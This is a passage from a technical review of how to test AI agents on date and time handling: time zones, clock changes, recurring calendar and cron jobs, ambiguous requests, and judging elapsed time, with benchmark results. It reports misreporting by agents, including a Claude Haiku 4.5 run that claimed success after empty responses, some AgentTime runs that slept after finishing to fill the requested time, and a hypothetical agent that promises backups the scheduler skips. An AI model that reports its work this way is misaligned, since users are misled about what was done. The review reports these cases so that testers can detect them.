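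Wrong formats and wrong times both matter for an agent, but they need different fixes. A person can understand "The job ends at 3:15 in the morning", but a program that expects a timestamp may stop when it receives that sentence. Requiring a stricter format or adding a small conversion step can fix this, but neither will correct a wrong hour.

The format score accepts any of the five forms for any question, so a bare date counts as valid even when the question requires a timestamp. It is better for testers to check for the form each question requires.

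### Training on synthetic questions

The researchers also trained five of the models on the 60,011 synthetic questions. The four with usable results scored between 74.6% and 86.6% on the synthetic test. The three with valid results on both sets scored between 36.6% and 45.2% on the realistic questions.

Putting eight worked examples in the prompt often raised scores on the realistic questions more than this training did. Phi-4 scored 46.4% with the examples and 36.6% after training, and Llama scored 42.2% and 39.6%. Mistral was the exception, with 35.8% using the examples and 45.2% after training. The trained models had apparently learned a good deal about the generator's templates that did not help with questions worded differently.

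A small part of the drop may come from the answer formats. For ISO weeks, the synthetic answers are labels such as 2026-W53, while the 25 realistic answers are dates. A model that still answered with labels would get all 25 wrong, which would account for five percentage points of a drop that ranged from 36 to 47 points.

A tester who generates questions from templates should hold back some templates entirely, along with a set written by someone else, because new dates in familiar sentences make the test too easy.

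### Limits of the CivilTime-Bench results

The scores are poor evidence of what a current agent can do. None of the seven models was a leading one in late 2026. The five open models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are small, cheap versions of older models. No model had a date library, and the prompting tests capped answers at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, which leaves little room to work through a conversion step by step. The questions are easy to reuse with a stronger model, a higher token limit and tools.

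Missing answers distort one of the comparisons. GPT-5-nano's score on the realistic questions appeared to fall from 76.6% with two worked examples to 67.8% with eight. But the model answered 478 of the 500 questions in the two-example run and only 412 in the eight-example run, and the scorer counted missing answers as wrong. Of the questions it answered, the model got 80% right with two examples and 82% with eight. A tester should report accuracy on all questions and on answered questions, because a missing answer fails the user but may have nothing to do with dates.

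The stored answers for ambiguous times are a more serious problem. In 964 of the synthetic test's 1,134 questions of this type, the stored answer is the same instant written twice, which the scorer reduces to a single time. If the local time occurs twice, the scorer marks an agent wrong for correctly giving both instants, and if it occurs only once, the question does not test ambiguity. Scores on these questions are therefore a poor measure of whether a model can recognise a repeated hour. With the full prompt, Mistral scored 69.0% on them but only 16.2% on the synthetic test as a whole.

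Testers can catch faults like this before they run any agent. Every answer marked ambiguous should contain two instants with the same local time and different offsets. Recalculating the whole answer key with a second date library is also worthwhile, since any disagreement points to a bug or an unstated policy.

### Where models went wrong in 2025

*Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) investigates which step of a time-zone question causes errors. It tests eight open models on 332,928 questions about 289 places. Each question gives the date and time in one place. Some then ask for the time there a few hours later, which needs only arithmetic. Others ask for the current time in a second place, and the hardest ask for the time in the second place a few hours later.

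The best model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, got almost all of the first kind right, 56.1% of the second and 33.4% of the hardest. One of the researchers then classified 200 of its wrong answers to the hardest questions:

| Error | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong offset for at least one place | 48.2% |
| Mishandled daylight saving time | 25.3% |
| Right offsets, but a miscalculated time difference | 22.3% |

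Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because the same model often had the offset it needed but did not use it in the longer calculation. It gave the correct offset for 90.0% of the places when asked directly, and adding the time zones to the hardest questions raised its score on them from 33.4% to 76.3%.

Llama 3 dates from 2024, so these percentages are outdated, but the method is still useful. If an agent gets a conversion wrong, the tester can ask for each offset separately and then repeat the question with the offsets supplied. The results show whether the agent lacked the fact, failed to use it or miscalculated. The questions should include small towns as well as capitals, because Llama 3 did worse on places whose names were less familiar to it.

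Holtermann and colleagues let models reply in ordinary sentences and used text patterns to extract the time. The results matched human marking on at least 98% of a test sample for each model. This method suits a chat assistant better than a strict format, but the tester has to check the patterns against human marking first.

### Clocks and calendars in images

Agents also have to read dates and times from images, such as calendar screenshots and photographs of wall clocks. *Lost in Time* (2025) tested both skills with clock faces and ten years of calendar pages. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the best model on the clock questions read 22.6% of the clocks correctly, and a different model answered 80% of the calendar questions correctly. One calendar question asked for the 153rd day of the year, which is 2 June in an ordinary year and 1 June in a leap year. Asking it about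 one year of each kind makes a good pair of test items.

Clock reading has improved quickly but unevenly. ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* has four kinds of questions: reading a clock or recognising that it shows an impossible time, adding or subtracting time, rotating a hand, and converting to another time zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model scored 13.3% in the first results. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6%, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 8.9%. People score about 90%. When people misread a clock, their median error is three minutes, compared with one to three hours for models, according to Stanford HAI.

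Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell well short of human accuracy on the clock images in *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), scoring 22.0% under a strict tolerance and 41.0% under a looser one.

The newest evidence is indirect and comes from *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*. Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to draw clocks showing a requested time, then checked the results with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a specialist clock-reading program. The table shows how often each checker's reading matched the requested time, counting a match when both hands were within 6 degrees (one minute for the minute hand).

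| Reader | Quarter hours | Minutes that are not multiples of five |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist program | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |

Some of the drawings were wrong, so these figures don't measure the readers' accuracy alone. But the specialist program found both groups of drawings equally good, so the drop in the two general models' accuracy probably comes from their reading errors. A tester who uses only times like 3:00 and 7:15 would miss this drop.

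Training on clock pictures had the same problem as training on synthetic date questions. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) studied GPT-4.1. Stanford HAI reports that after training on 5,000 synthetic clock images, the model did better on familiar designs but not on real photographs, distorted dials or thinner hands.

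A tester can separate errors in reading a clock from errors in arithmetic by running a task twice, once with a picture of the clock and once with the same time written out. An analog clock does not show whether it is morning or afternoon, so the question has to say which. If the agent can get a calendar as text, through a file or a tool, that is safer than reading it from a picture.

### Why not just call a date library?

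Most agents can run code, and a good date library doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so it may seem pointless to test whether a model can add 45 minutes across a clock change without running code.

This objection is largely right for fully specified questions. *SPAN* (2025) tested conversions between the Gregorian calendar and other calendars. An agent that wrote code and called a conversion tool was reliable, with a few errors from code that failed to run or had small logical bugs. Web search barely helped, and models trained to reason at length were not good enough without the tool. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* also recommends using established libraries for real work and recording which rule versions they use.

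But a library needs inputs, and everyday requests often leave some of them out.

| Part of the task | What the library settles | What the agent still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | The offset of a named zone at a given moment | Whether "Portland" is in Oregon or Maine |
| Missing or repeated hour | Which instants match the local time, if the code checks | Whether to move the event, reject it or ask |
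| Rule version | The result under the installed release | Whether that release is recent enough |
| Duration | The seconds between two instants | Whether "a day later" means 24 hours or the same clock time |
| Business days | Which dates are weekdays | Which holidays count |

A library's defaults can also hide the fact that a local time is invalid or ambiguous. Python's standard `zoneinfo` module accepts 02:30 on 14 March 2027 in New York without an error, and calling `isoformat()` on the result gives `2027-03-14T02:30:00-05:00`. This string has a valid format and an offset, but New York clocks skip that time when daylight saving time begins. The time 01:30 on 7 November occurs twice, and Python uses the first occurrence unless the code specifies the second. An agent that copies either result into a calendar is relying on the library's default instead of an explicit policy for such times.

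### Running each item with and without code

The most informative approach is to test every item with and without tools. With tools, the agent can execute code and use a date library with a stated release of the time-zone database. The wording should be the same in both conditions, and the answer limit should be high enough for the agent to show its working. Each item needs several runs in each condition, so that a statistical test can show whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

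| Without code | With code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The agent can handle the item |
| Wrong | Right | It miscalculated or misremembered a rule, and the library corrected it |
| Wrong | Wrong | It misread the zone or policy, or the answer key is wrong |
| Right | Wrong | The code has a bug, or the library is out of date |

The last row is easy to overlook. A model with recent training data may produce Calgary's new offset while the agent's library, still on release 2026a, returns the old one. The agent may then use the library's result instead of the model's correct answer.

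If the log shows that an agent answered from memory when it could have run code, that run belongs with the runs without code, even if the answer is right.

Once an agent uses code to answer nearly all the complete questions correctly, the tester can start removing information. Without the policy line, "Send the report at 01:30 on 7 November 2027, New York time" has two possible answers, 05:30 and 06:30 UTC. The agent passes if it asks which one the user wants, or chooses one and says so. If it schedules the report for 05:30 UTC without comment, the tester should count that as a failure, even though the library raised no error and New York clocks will show 01:30 when the report goes out.

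## Testing meetings, reminders and recurring jobs

An agent can give the right time in a conversation and still enter the wrong time in a calendar. For meetings and scheduled jobs, the tester should therefore grade the resulting calendar or job log, and use the agent's final message only to check whether it reported the result correctly.

Three requests from 2026, all set in New York time, work well as test cases: a nightly backup at 02:30, a nightly job at 01:30, and a weekly call at 09:00 with a colleague in London. All three are ordinary for most of the year.

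### A nightly backup at 02:30

On 8 March 2026 the backup fell in New York's missing hour. What happens then depends on the software that the agent uses.

Most calendar programs exchange events in the iCalendar format. Its standard, *RFC 5545 iCalendar* (Desruisseaux, 2009), requires software to read a time skipped when clocks go forward using the offset from before the gap, which moves the backup to 03:30.

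The standard originally contradicted itself, as one sentence required software to drop any recurring event that falls at a missing time, while a later one applied the rule above. Under a 2015 correction in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, software should move the event to 03:30, as Apple's and Google's calendars already did, and drop only events on invalid dates such as 30 February. The RFC Editor never changes a published standard, so the wrong sentence is still in the original text, and an agent that relies on it will leave out the backup.

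Job schedulers follow their own rules. Cron, the usual scheduler on Unix-like systems, starts commands at times given in a short code, such as `30 2 * * *` for 02:30 every day in the machine's time zone. The table compares iCalendar with three schedulers, each set to New York time. Behaviour varies between versions, so a tester should confirm it before writing an answer key.

| Software | 02:30 on 8 March 2026 | 01:30 on 1 November 2026 |
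|---|---|---|
| iCalendar, as corrected | 03:30 (07:30 UTC) | Once, at 05:30 UTC |
| Cron on Debian Linux | Just after 03:00 (07:00 UTC) | Once, at 05:30 UTC |
| Amazon EventBridge Scheduler | No run | Once |
| robfig/cron, a library for Go programs | No run | Twice, at 05:30 and 06:30 UTC |

If the task does not state a policy, the tester can accept any of these results for 8 March, as long as the agent describes it correctly. An agent that uses Amazon's scheduler and promises a backup "every night" has made a false report.

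A common mistake appears only on the following night. Suppose the server runs on UTC, and the agent sets up the job in February by converting 02:30 to 07:30 UTC and writing `30 7 * * *`. On 8 March the backup runs at 03:30 New York time, which matches the iCalendar rule. On 9 March it runs at 03:30 again, although 02:30 exists that night, and it stays an hour late until November. Some calendar software has had a bug with the same symptom, in which the clock change moved one event and all later ones moved too. The job log should therefore cover at least one night on each side of the change.

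The tester also has to let the clock run through the change. Debian's cron treats a jump of more than three hours as a clock correction and does not run the jobs that were skipped, so moving a virtual machine straight from 7 to 9 March leaves no backup in the log for the 8th. Running the clock from 01:55 to 03:35 on 8 March takes only 40 minutes, because it skips an hour.

### A job that meets 01:30 twice

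On 1 November 2026, the job's 01:30 start fell in the hour that repeats when the clocks go back. Under the iCalendar standard, 01:30 on that date means the first occurrence. If a scheduler runs the job both times, a duplicate backup may do little harm, but a duplicate payroll run could pay everyone twice.

A tester can give an agent a payment script and a scheduler that repeats the run, then count the payments. A careful agent might move the job to 04:00 with the user's agreement, or make the script record each payment date and stop if it has already paid that day. The log must give times in UTC or with offsets, because otherwise the tester can't tell whether two entries marked 01:30 are two runs or one run recorded twice.

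Debian's cron applies its special treatment for clock changes only to jobs with a fixed hour, so a job set for half past every hour should run 23 times on 8 March and 25 times on 1 November. An agent that checks the logs and reports a missing backup on 8 March has raised a false alarm.

Some software doesn't follow the standard at the repeated hour. libical's *Known RFC Exceptions* states that this calendar library doesn't apply the first-occurrence rule to the times it reads from calendar files, so some durations are wrong. Under the standard, an event from 01:30 to 03:00 on 1 November lasts two and a half hours, but a program that uses the second 01:30 calculates one and a half hours.

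A test of an event that spans a clock change should state whether the end time or the length must stay fixed. A night shift from 22:00 on 7 March to 06:00 on 8 March lasted seven hours in New York. If an agent stores it as "22:00, eight hours", the shift ends at 07:00, an hour into the day shift. The same shift starting on 31 October lasted nine hours. CalConnect (2006), an industry group for calendar software, advised storing an explicit period for the affected date when an event needs a particular length.

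### A weekly call between New York and London

The call is every Monday at 09:00 New York time, which is normally 14:00 in London. The United States put its clocks forward on 8 March 2026 and Britain on 29 March, so the call fell at 13:00 in London on 9, 16 and 23 March. It was also at 13:00 on 26 October, because Britain's clocks went back a week earlier than New York's.

The agent should save the event with the zone America/New_York. The table shows what each participant sees if it chooses something else.

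| Saved as | 2 March | 9 to 23 March | 30 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00, America/New_York (correct) | New York 09:00, London 14:00 | New York 09:00, London 13:00 | New York 09:00, London 14:00 |
| 14:00, Europe/London | New York 09:00, London 14:00 | New York 10:00, London 14:00 | New York 09:00, London 14:00 |
| 14:00 UTC | New York 09:00, London 14:00 | New York 10:00, London 14:00 | New York 10:00, London 15:00 |

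All three versions look right on 2 March, so a test that checks only the first event will pass them all, including the UTC version, which has the same weakness as the Vancouver meeting described earlier.

ICalendar also allows a time with no zone, which every calendar treats as local time. If the agent saves 09:00 this way, the colleague in London joins at 09:00 London time, five hours early. A time without a zone is right for some personal reminders, such as "take the tablets at 08:00 wherever I am".

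A correctly saved call can still clash with another meeting. To test this, the tester can give the London colleague another meeting at 13:00 on 16 March. The agent should find the clash when it creates the series and tell the user, without moving the other 51 calls of the year.

### The 31st and 29 February

Under the iCalendar standard, a monthly event that starts on 31 January happens only in the seven months with 31 days. A yearly event on 29 February happens only in leap years. Cron also skips dates that don't exist, so `0 9 31 * *` runs seven times a year.

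Users rarely want a recurring event to be skipped when its date doesn't exist in a given month or year. In *Non-Gregorian Recurrence Rules* (RFC 7529), an extension to the standard, Daboo and Yakushev (2015) added a setting called SKIP, which lets the event move to a nearby date. By default, the event is still skipped.

| Setting | Monthly from 31 January 2027: second event | Yearly from 29 February 2028: second event |
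|---|---|---|
| `SKIP=OMIT` (default) | 31 March 2027 | 29 February 2032 |
| `SKIP=BACKWARD` | 28 February 2027 | 28 February 2029 |
| `SKIP=FORWARD` | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2029 |

A program that does not support the extension may reject the event or treat it as a one-time event. Even if an agent writes a correct rule, the user may get one rent reminder instead of twelve a year, so the agent should read the calendar back and check the later dates.

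For rent due on the last day of each month, `BYMONTHDAY=-1` is simpler and does not need the extension. Daboo and Yakushev point out that someone who creates a monthly event on 31 January probably means the last day. The same guess would be risky for an event created on 30 January. If that event repeats on the 30th and moves to an earlier day only when a month has no 30th, it falls on 30 March, while a last-day event falls on 31 March.

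A birthday on 29 February has no such obvious reading. Some people celebrate on 28 February and others on 1 March, so the agent should ask which date to use or say which it chose. For a contract, the terms may specify the date.

### Counting the events

A recurring event can have the right time and still stop too early. When an iCalendar event has a time zone, its end limit, UNTIL, must be in UTC. One example in the standard describes an event every three hours from 09:00 to 17:00 in New York but mistakenly gives the limit as 17:00 UTC, which was 13:00 there. That limit would have left out the 15:00 event. A correction listed by the RFC Editor changes it to 21:00 UTC.

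A tester can reproduce this fault by asking for a class at 21:00 New York time every Thursday in December 2026. The month has five Thursdays, but the last class starts at 02:00 UTC on 1 January. An agent that ends the series at the end of 31 December in UTC creates only four classes.

An agent asked to run a report at 09:00 on the first Monday of each month might write the cron schedule `0 9 1-7 * 1`, expecting cron to require both a date from the 1st to the 7th and a Monday. But when both day fields are restricted, cron runs the job if either one matches. In January 2027, the report would run on each of the first seven days and on the three later Mondays, ten times instead of once. Because these runs include the correct one on 4 January, a tester has to check every run in the month to catch the error.

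### Ambiguous requests and when to ask

People often leave out details that a scheduler needs, so the answer key should list the readings of a request that a reasonable person might intend.

| Request | Plausible readings |
|---|---|
| "Next Friday", written on Wednesday 9 December 2026 | 11 December or 18 December |
| "Midnight on Tuesday", about 15 December | The start of the 15th or the start of the 16th |
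| "By end of day" on 9 December, from New York to a colleague in San Francisco | 17:00 or midnight, in either city: 22:00 UTC that day, or 01:00, 05:00 or 08:00 UTC the next |
| "Remind me at 09:00 every day", from a New Yorker about to fly to London | 09:00 in New York or 09:00 wherever the user is |

Context sometimes shows which midnight a user means. In a sample task from *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), an agent must schedule a meteor shower party for "this Saturday at midnight" and a session to set up the telescopes on Saturday evening. The setup should come before the party, so the party almost certainly belongs at the end of Saturday, which a calendar stores as 00:00 on Sunday. An agent that schedules the party for 00:00 on Saturday has overlooked the order of the two events.

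Without such a clue, the agent should decide whether to ask based on how serious a mistake would be. For a private reminder about a deadline at "midnight on Tuesday", it can choose the earlier reading and tell the user. Invitations to ten people are harder to take back, so it should ask before sending them. The question should offer actual dates, such as "Friday 11 or Friday 18 December?", because "Do you mean this Friday or next Friday?" is still ambiguous.

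A tester also needs to catch agents that ask too many questions. Each ambiguous request can be paired with a clear version, such as "next Friday, the 18th". The tester then counts how often the agent fails to ask about the ambiguous version and how often it asks about the clear one. A simulated user that has been given one fixed meaning for each request can answer the agent's questions. If the agent guesses that meaning correctly, the calendar will be right, so the tester can only tell whether it asked by checking the conversation log.

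A good assistant would also remember the answer. *PEARL* (2026) introduces CalConflictBench, in which an agent handles a series of calendar conflicts and receives feedback after each decision. The agents were weak at working out a user's preferences and applying them over a long series. The same design would suit date phrases. If a user has explained that "next Friday" means the Friday of the following week, the agent should not need to ask again a month later.

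### What scheduling benchmarks have measured

Researchers have mostly tested whether models can find a free slot for a meeting. *NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) gave models everyone's schedule in the prompt and tested whether they could find a time for a meeting of 30 minutes or an hour. Half the design varied the number of people from two to seven on a single day, and the other half varied the number of days, up to five, for two people. Extra conditions, such as "the earliest time", ensured that each of the 1,000 problems had only one right answer. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved 48.9%.

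Newer models score higher. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report 82.9% for GPT-5.4 and 93.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, averaged over three runs of 50 problems. They consider the benchmark saturated for such models. Adding a formal planning program raised GPT-5.4's score only to 85.3% and left Gemini's unchanged. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Zheng and colleagues required an exact match, while the newer study used a language model as the judge.

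Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also did well on harder conditions. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), models had to find a free slot while respecting priorities and leaving gaps between events. O1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 improved markedly on the priority and gap conditions.

The calendar problems in *NATURAL PLAN* use weekdays without dates or time zones, but a tester can easily add them. Suppose one person in New York is free from 09:00 to 17:00 and another in London is free only from 13:00 to 13:30. On Monday 2 March 2026 they have no common slot, since 13:00 in London is 08:00 in New York. A week later, 13:00 in London is 09:00 in New York, so they can meet. An agent that always assumes a five-hour difference will get the first date right but wrongly report no slot on the second.

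Real assistants often can't see everyone's calendar. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave each of five agents a private 16-slot calendar and had them exchange messages to arrange five meetings, one after another. Each meeting involved three of the agents, which could move existing events for a penalty. A meeting counted as a success only if all three entered it in the same slot and earlier meetings still matched across calendars.

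Seven models worked in mixed teams on 90 such tasks. When every event cost the same to move, success ranged from 77.0% for Llama 4 Maverick to 93.3% for Qwen 3.6 Plus. When costs varied, the range was 76.8% to 84.4%. A model's score depended partly on its teammates, so small differences mean little. The success rate also didn't capture poor choices about which events to move. GPT-5.4 Mini's average unnecessary cost rose from 0.40 to 1.49 when costs varied, because it moved events it should have left alone.

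The slots in *CalBench* are abstract and have no time zones. Giving each agent its slots in local time would add a realistic problem. An agent in New York could propose "Monday at two" and an agent in London could agree, but each would schedule the meeting for a different time. The existing check that all participants chose the same slot would catch this if the tester compares UTC times.

Pysklo and colleagues come closest to testing real calendar work. Their agents write code that calls copies of four workplace services, including Google Calendar. The harness records the service's data before and after each task and compares the changes with the expected ones. Any other change, such as deleting an unrelated event, reduces the task's score to zero.

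Nine models attempted the 60 calendar tasks. Without documentation for the service, their scores ranged from 41.4 out of 100 for Llama 4 Scout to 87.5 for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.3 on file management but 62.2 on the calendar. The researchers suspect that reasoning about time and looking up free slots caused the difficulty, but did not test this separately. Better models now exist, so the method is more useful than the scores. *Agent-Diff* also tests actions, whereas *When 1+1 ≠ 2* tests only written answers and leaves interactive tasks for future work.

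### Scheduled tasks in AI products

Some AI products have their own schedulers. ChatGPT, for example, has let users schedule prompts since January 2025. No one seems to have published a detailed post-mortem of a clock-change failure in such a feature. Users usually can't see which rules the scheduler follows when a clock change skips or repeats an hour, so a tester has to find out by experiment.

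A tester can't change the clock on a hosted product, but can use Vancouver's time zone to check for outdated rules on any winter day. The tester sets the account's time zone to Vancouver and schedules a daily message for 09:00. Since the law changed, 09:00 in Vancouver is 16:00 UTC all year round. A message that arrives at 17:00 UTC in December suggests that the product still uses the old rule. Delays of a few minutes are normal for many schedulers, so the test should allow for them.

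For the other cases, the tester has to wait. Before New York's clocks go forward on 14 March 2027, the tester can schedule two daily tasks in New York time, one at 02:30 and one at 09:00, and let them run until 16 March. Each task should send a message to a server that records when it arrives, because a time written by the model may be wrong. A task scheduled for 01:30 on 7 November 2027, when the clocks go back, will show whether the product runs it twice.

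If a task runs at the wrong time, the tester should check the schedule that the product displays. If it shows 10:00 for a task requested for 09:00, the model probably misread the request or converted the time incorrectly. If the displayed time is correct, the scheduler is the more likely cause.

### Checking the final state

The same checks suit all of these tasks, whether the agent uses a calendar, cron or a product's own scheduler.

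| Check | What the tester reads | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Right moment | The UTC time of each event or run, before and after a clock change | The backup runs at 03:30 from 9 March onwards |
| Right number | Every event or run in the period | Two payroll runs on 1 November, or four Thursday classes instead of five |
| Right time for every participant | Each person's calendar, in that person's zone | The colleague in London sees 09:00 |
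| No other changes | The difference between the data before and after | The agent moves an unrelated lunch to make room |
| Correct report | The final message, compared with the calendar or log | The agent promises a backup on a night that the scheduler skips |

The tester should compare moments instead of text, since 09:00 UTC-05:00 and 14:00 UTC are the same moment. Recurring events need a further check, because two rules can agree today and differ after the next clock change. The safest method is to have the calendar program list the events for a year and compare that list with the answer key.

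A test should score the agent's report to the user separately from the task itself. In one *Agent-Diff* run, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to organise files, used the wrong part of the service, received empty responses and then claimed success. With a calendar, the user might not discover that such a claim is false until the day of the meeting. If the agent instead admits that it could not create the event, it has still failed the task, but the user can fix the problem in time.

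## Testing judgements of elapsed time

An agent that knows today's date can still misjudge how much time has passed. It may quote a hotel price it looked up three days ago, or stop after ten minutes when the user asked for an hour of work. These mistakes need separate tests, because a test of old information must account for how fast the outside world changes, while a test of working time measures only the agent's own behaviour.

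### When to look something up again

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) introduced TicToc, a set of conversations for testing whether an agent repeats a lookup when it should. In each conversation, an agent has already used a tool, and the user then asks a follow-up question, which the agent can answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again. The 76 scenarios range from airport codes, which hardly ever change, to live auction prices.

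The researchers generated most of the conversations with GPT-4o and kept 1,864 after checking them. They gave each one three different gaps before the last question, depending on how fast the information changes:

| Speed of change | Example | Average short gap | Average medium gap | Average long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Airline baggage rules | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate | Hotel rooms and rates | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
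| Fast | Live auction prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged each of the resulting 5,592 cases. They chose between a direct answer (0 points), leaning towards a direct answer (1), leaning towards a tool call (2) and a tool call (3). An average below 0.5 is a clear vote for answering directly, and one above 2.5 is a clear vote for calling the tool. The researchers dropped the cases in between, which left 3,016. (One passage of the paper attaches the two thresholds to the wrong answers, but its appendix on training confirms the scale given here. The same passage counts 1,112 cases for a tool call and 1,904 for a direct answer, and these numbers may be swapped too.)

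Because the two groups differ in size, the researchers scored models by balanced accuracy, which they call the normalized alignment rate:

```
balanced accuracy = 1/2 × (a/A + b/B)
```

Here A is the number of cases where people wanted a tool call, and a is the number of those where the agent made one. B is the number of cases where people wanted a direct answer, and b is the number of those where the agent gave one. Suppose A is 100 and B is 200. An agent that calls the tool in 70 of the 100 and answers directly in 120 of the 200 scores ½ × (70% + 60%) = 65%. An agent that never calls the tool scores ½ × (0% + 100%) = 50%, the same as guessing, although it agrees with people in two thirds of all cases.

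None of the 18 models exceeded 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, most were close to 50% and the best was just above 55%. Timestamps made most models call tools more often in both groups, not only in the group where people wanted them to. Stating the gap directly, as in "2 minutes passed", added at most four percentage points, so subtracting the timestamps was not the main difficulty. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar. A tester should therefore vary the number of messages and the length of the gap independently.

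Prompting helped only some models. A one-line reminder that the environment may change had little effect. A longer instruction with examples, such as that a plant's soil can't dry out in five minutes but will in four days, considerably improved OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but did little for most others. Training with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses, was much more effective. It greatly improved all five open models it was tried on, each with at most 8 billion parameters, on scenarios that were not in their training data.

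The models in this study are no longer current, and the score records only whether a model tried to call a tool, not whether the call or the final answer was right.

Checking the environment again can help or hurt an agent. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), forcing agents to refresh their view of the environment raised success by 13 percentage points when their information was out of date, but lowered it by 9 when it was current. The check can also take too long. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a model had to click on a slowly moving balloon. It succeeded every time with its original click and failed every time when it restarted its reasoning with a newer view. Tests should include some cases in which checking again is a mistake.

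### Knowing the date but not using it

Some newer models look up the time but then do not use it. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a conversation about an appointment, such as a health check on 6 May, with notes on how to prepare. The user returned one or four months after that date and asked how to plan the evening. Nothing in the conversation showed whether the appointment had taken place.

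When the prompt gave no date, the four models that showed their reasoning (of five tested) called a clock tool in 157 of 168 cases. Of the 92 scored answers that followed a clock call made after the appointment date, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming. The rate depended heavily on the model, as DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 20 of 24 answers and its successor, V4.1-Flash, in none of 21. Across several versions of the test, in 116 of 346 cases, the model noted in its visible reasoning that the date had passed but still told the user to prepare.

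Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the number of cases with the mistake from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. Adding a note with both dates and whether the appointment had passed reduced it from 73 to 0 of 123. A harness can easily generate such a note. The note probably helped more than stating the gap did in TicToc because comparing two dates is enough to tell whether an appointment has passed, whereas a TicToc agent also has to judge how fast the information changes.

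The note may have led the model to make a different mistake, assuming that the user had attended the event when nobody had said so. In 102 of 189 answers, the model used words associated with a completed event. This count overstates the problem because it includes cautious wording.

The saved conversation also contained a plan to rest "tonight" and continue preparing the next day, and some of the wrong answers repeated this plan almost word for word. Running the test with and without the plan would show how much of the error comes from outdated relative dates such as "tonight".

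### Working for a requested time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured whether agents work for as long as the user asks. It added a line such as "Please work on this task for a full 5 minutes" to 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to AI research. Each agent attempted every task three times, with requested durations that typically quadrupled, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes. The longest request was 60 hours. A monotonic timer outside the agent's container recorded the actual time.

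The main experiment compared two OpenAI models in OpenAI's Codex harness with an Anthropic model in Claude Code. A run counted as on time if it ended within 5% of the requested duration.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times |

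The typical deviation is the average factor by which runs missed the requested duration. A run asked to last 20 minutes is off by a factor of 2 if it ends after either 10 or 40 minutes. The average is a geometric mean, so factors of 2 and 8 average to 4, the square root of 2 × 8. For a 20-minute request, Astra's factor of 1.18 means finishing after about 17 or 24 minutes, and Fable's 2.86 means finishing after about 7 or 57.

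Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed rather than for the time requested. It ran late on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Fable worked only 1.9 times longer, compared with 12.1 times for Astra. Fable kept much closer to the requested time on open-ended tasks, where an agent can always find something to improve.

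To test whether the harness caused the difference, the researchers swapped harnesses on 34 tasks. The last column below follows from the slopes they fitted to the runtimes.

| Model | Harness | On time | Typical deviation | Increase in working time for a request 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 61% | 1.10 times | 13 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Code | 27% | 1.34 times | 8.7 times |
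| Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 5% | 3.14 times | 1.2 times |
| Fable 5.1 | Codex | 1% | 2.99 times | 1.9 times |

The model mattered much more than the harness, although Astra's on-time share fell by more than half in Claude Code. Some of that drop may be because the swapped runs went through a different provider. Astra's steps in those runs took a median of 25 seconds, while a 75-second request counts as on time only if the error is less than 4 seconds. For short requests, the typical deviation is therefore more informative than the on-time share.

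An agent can also finish on time without working the whole time. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed and could classify, the agent explicitly slept after appearing to finish, and in another 74 it rechecked earlier work. Sleeping may not hurt the result much, since only about a quarter of tasks scored higher with the longest requested time than with the shortest. But the user may be paying for the machine, or may believe that the agent spent the full time improving its work. A tester can search the log for sleep commands and check whether the agent told the user that it had finished early.

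The researchers ran each task only once per requested duration and used a single wording. An instruction such as "stop early if you have nothing left to improve" might give quite different results.

### Predicting and recalling a runtime

Astra was less accurate with forecasts than with requested times. The researchers asked the models how long each task would take, then ran it without requesting a time. Astra's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, Sol's by 3.8 and Fable's by 2.6. Most of the forecasts were too high.

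*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found larger errors in an older model, GPT-5. The model's median estimate for 68 short tasks was about six times the actual time. In 11 pairs of tasks, the task labelled harder was the quicker one, and GPT-5 correctly chose the slower task in only two of them. The tasks differ from those in AgentTime, so comparing the two sets of results does not directly measure progress.

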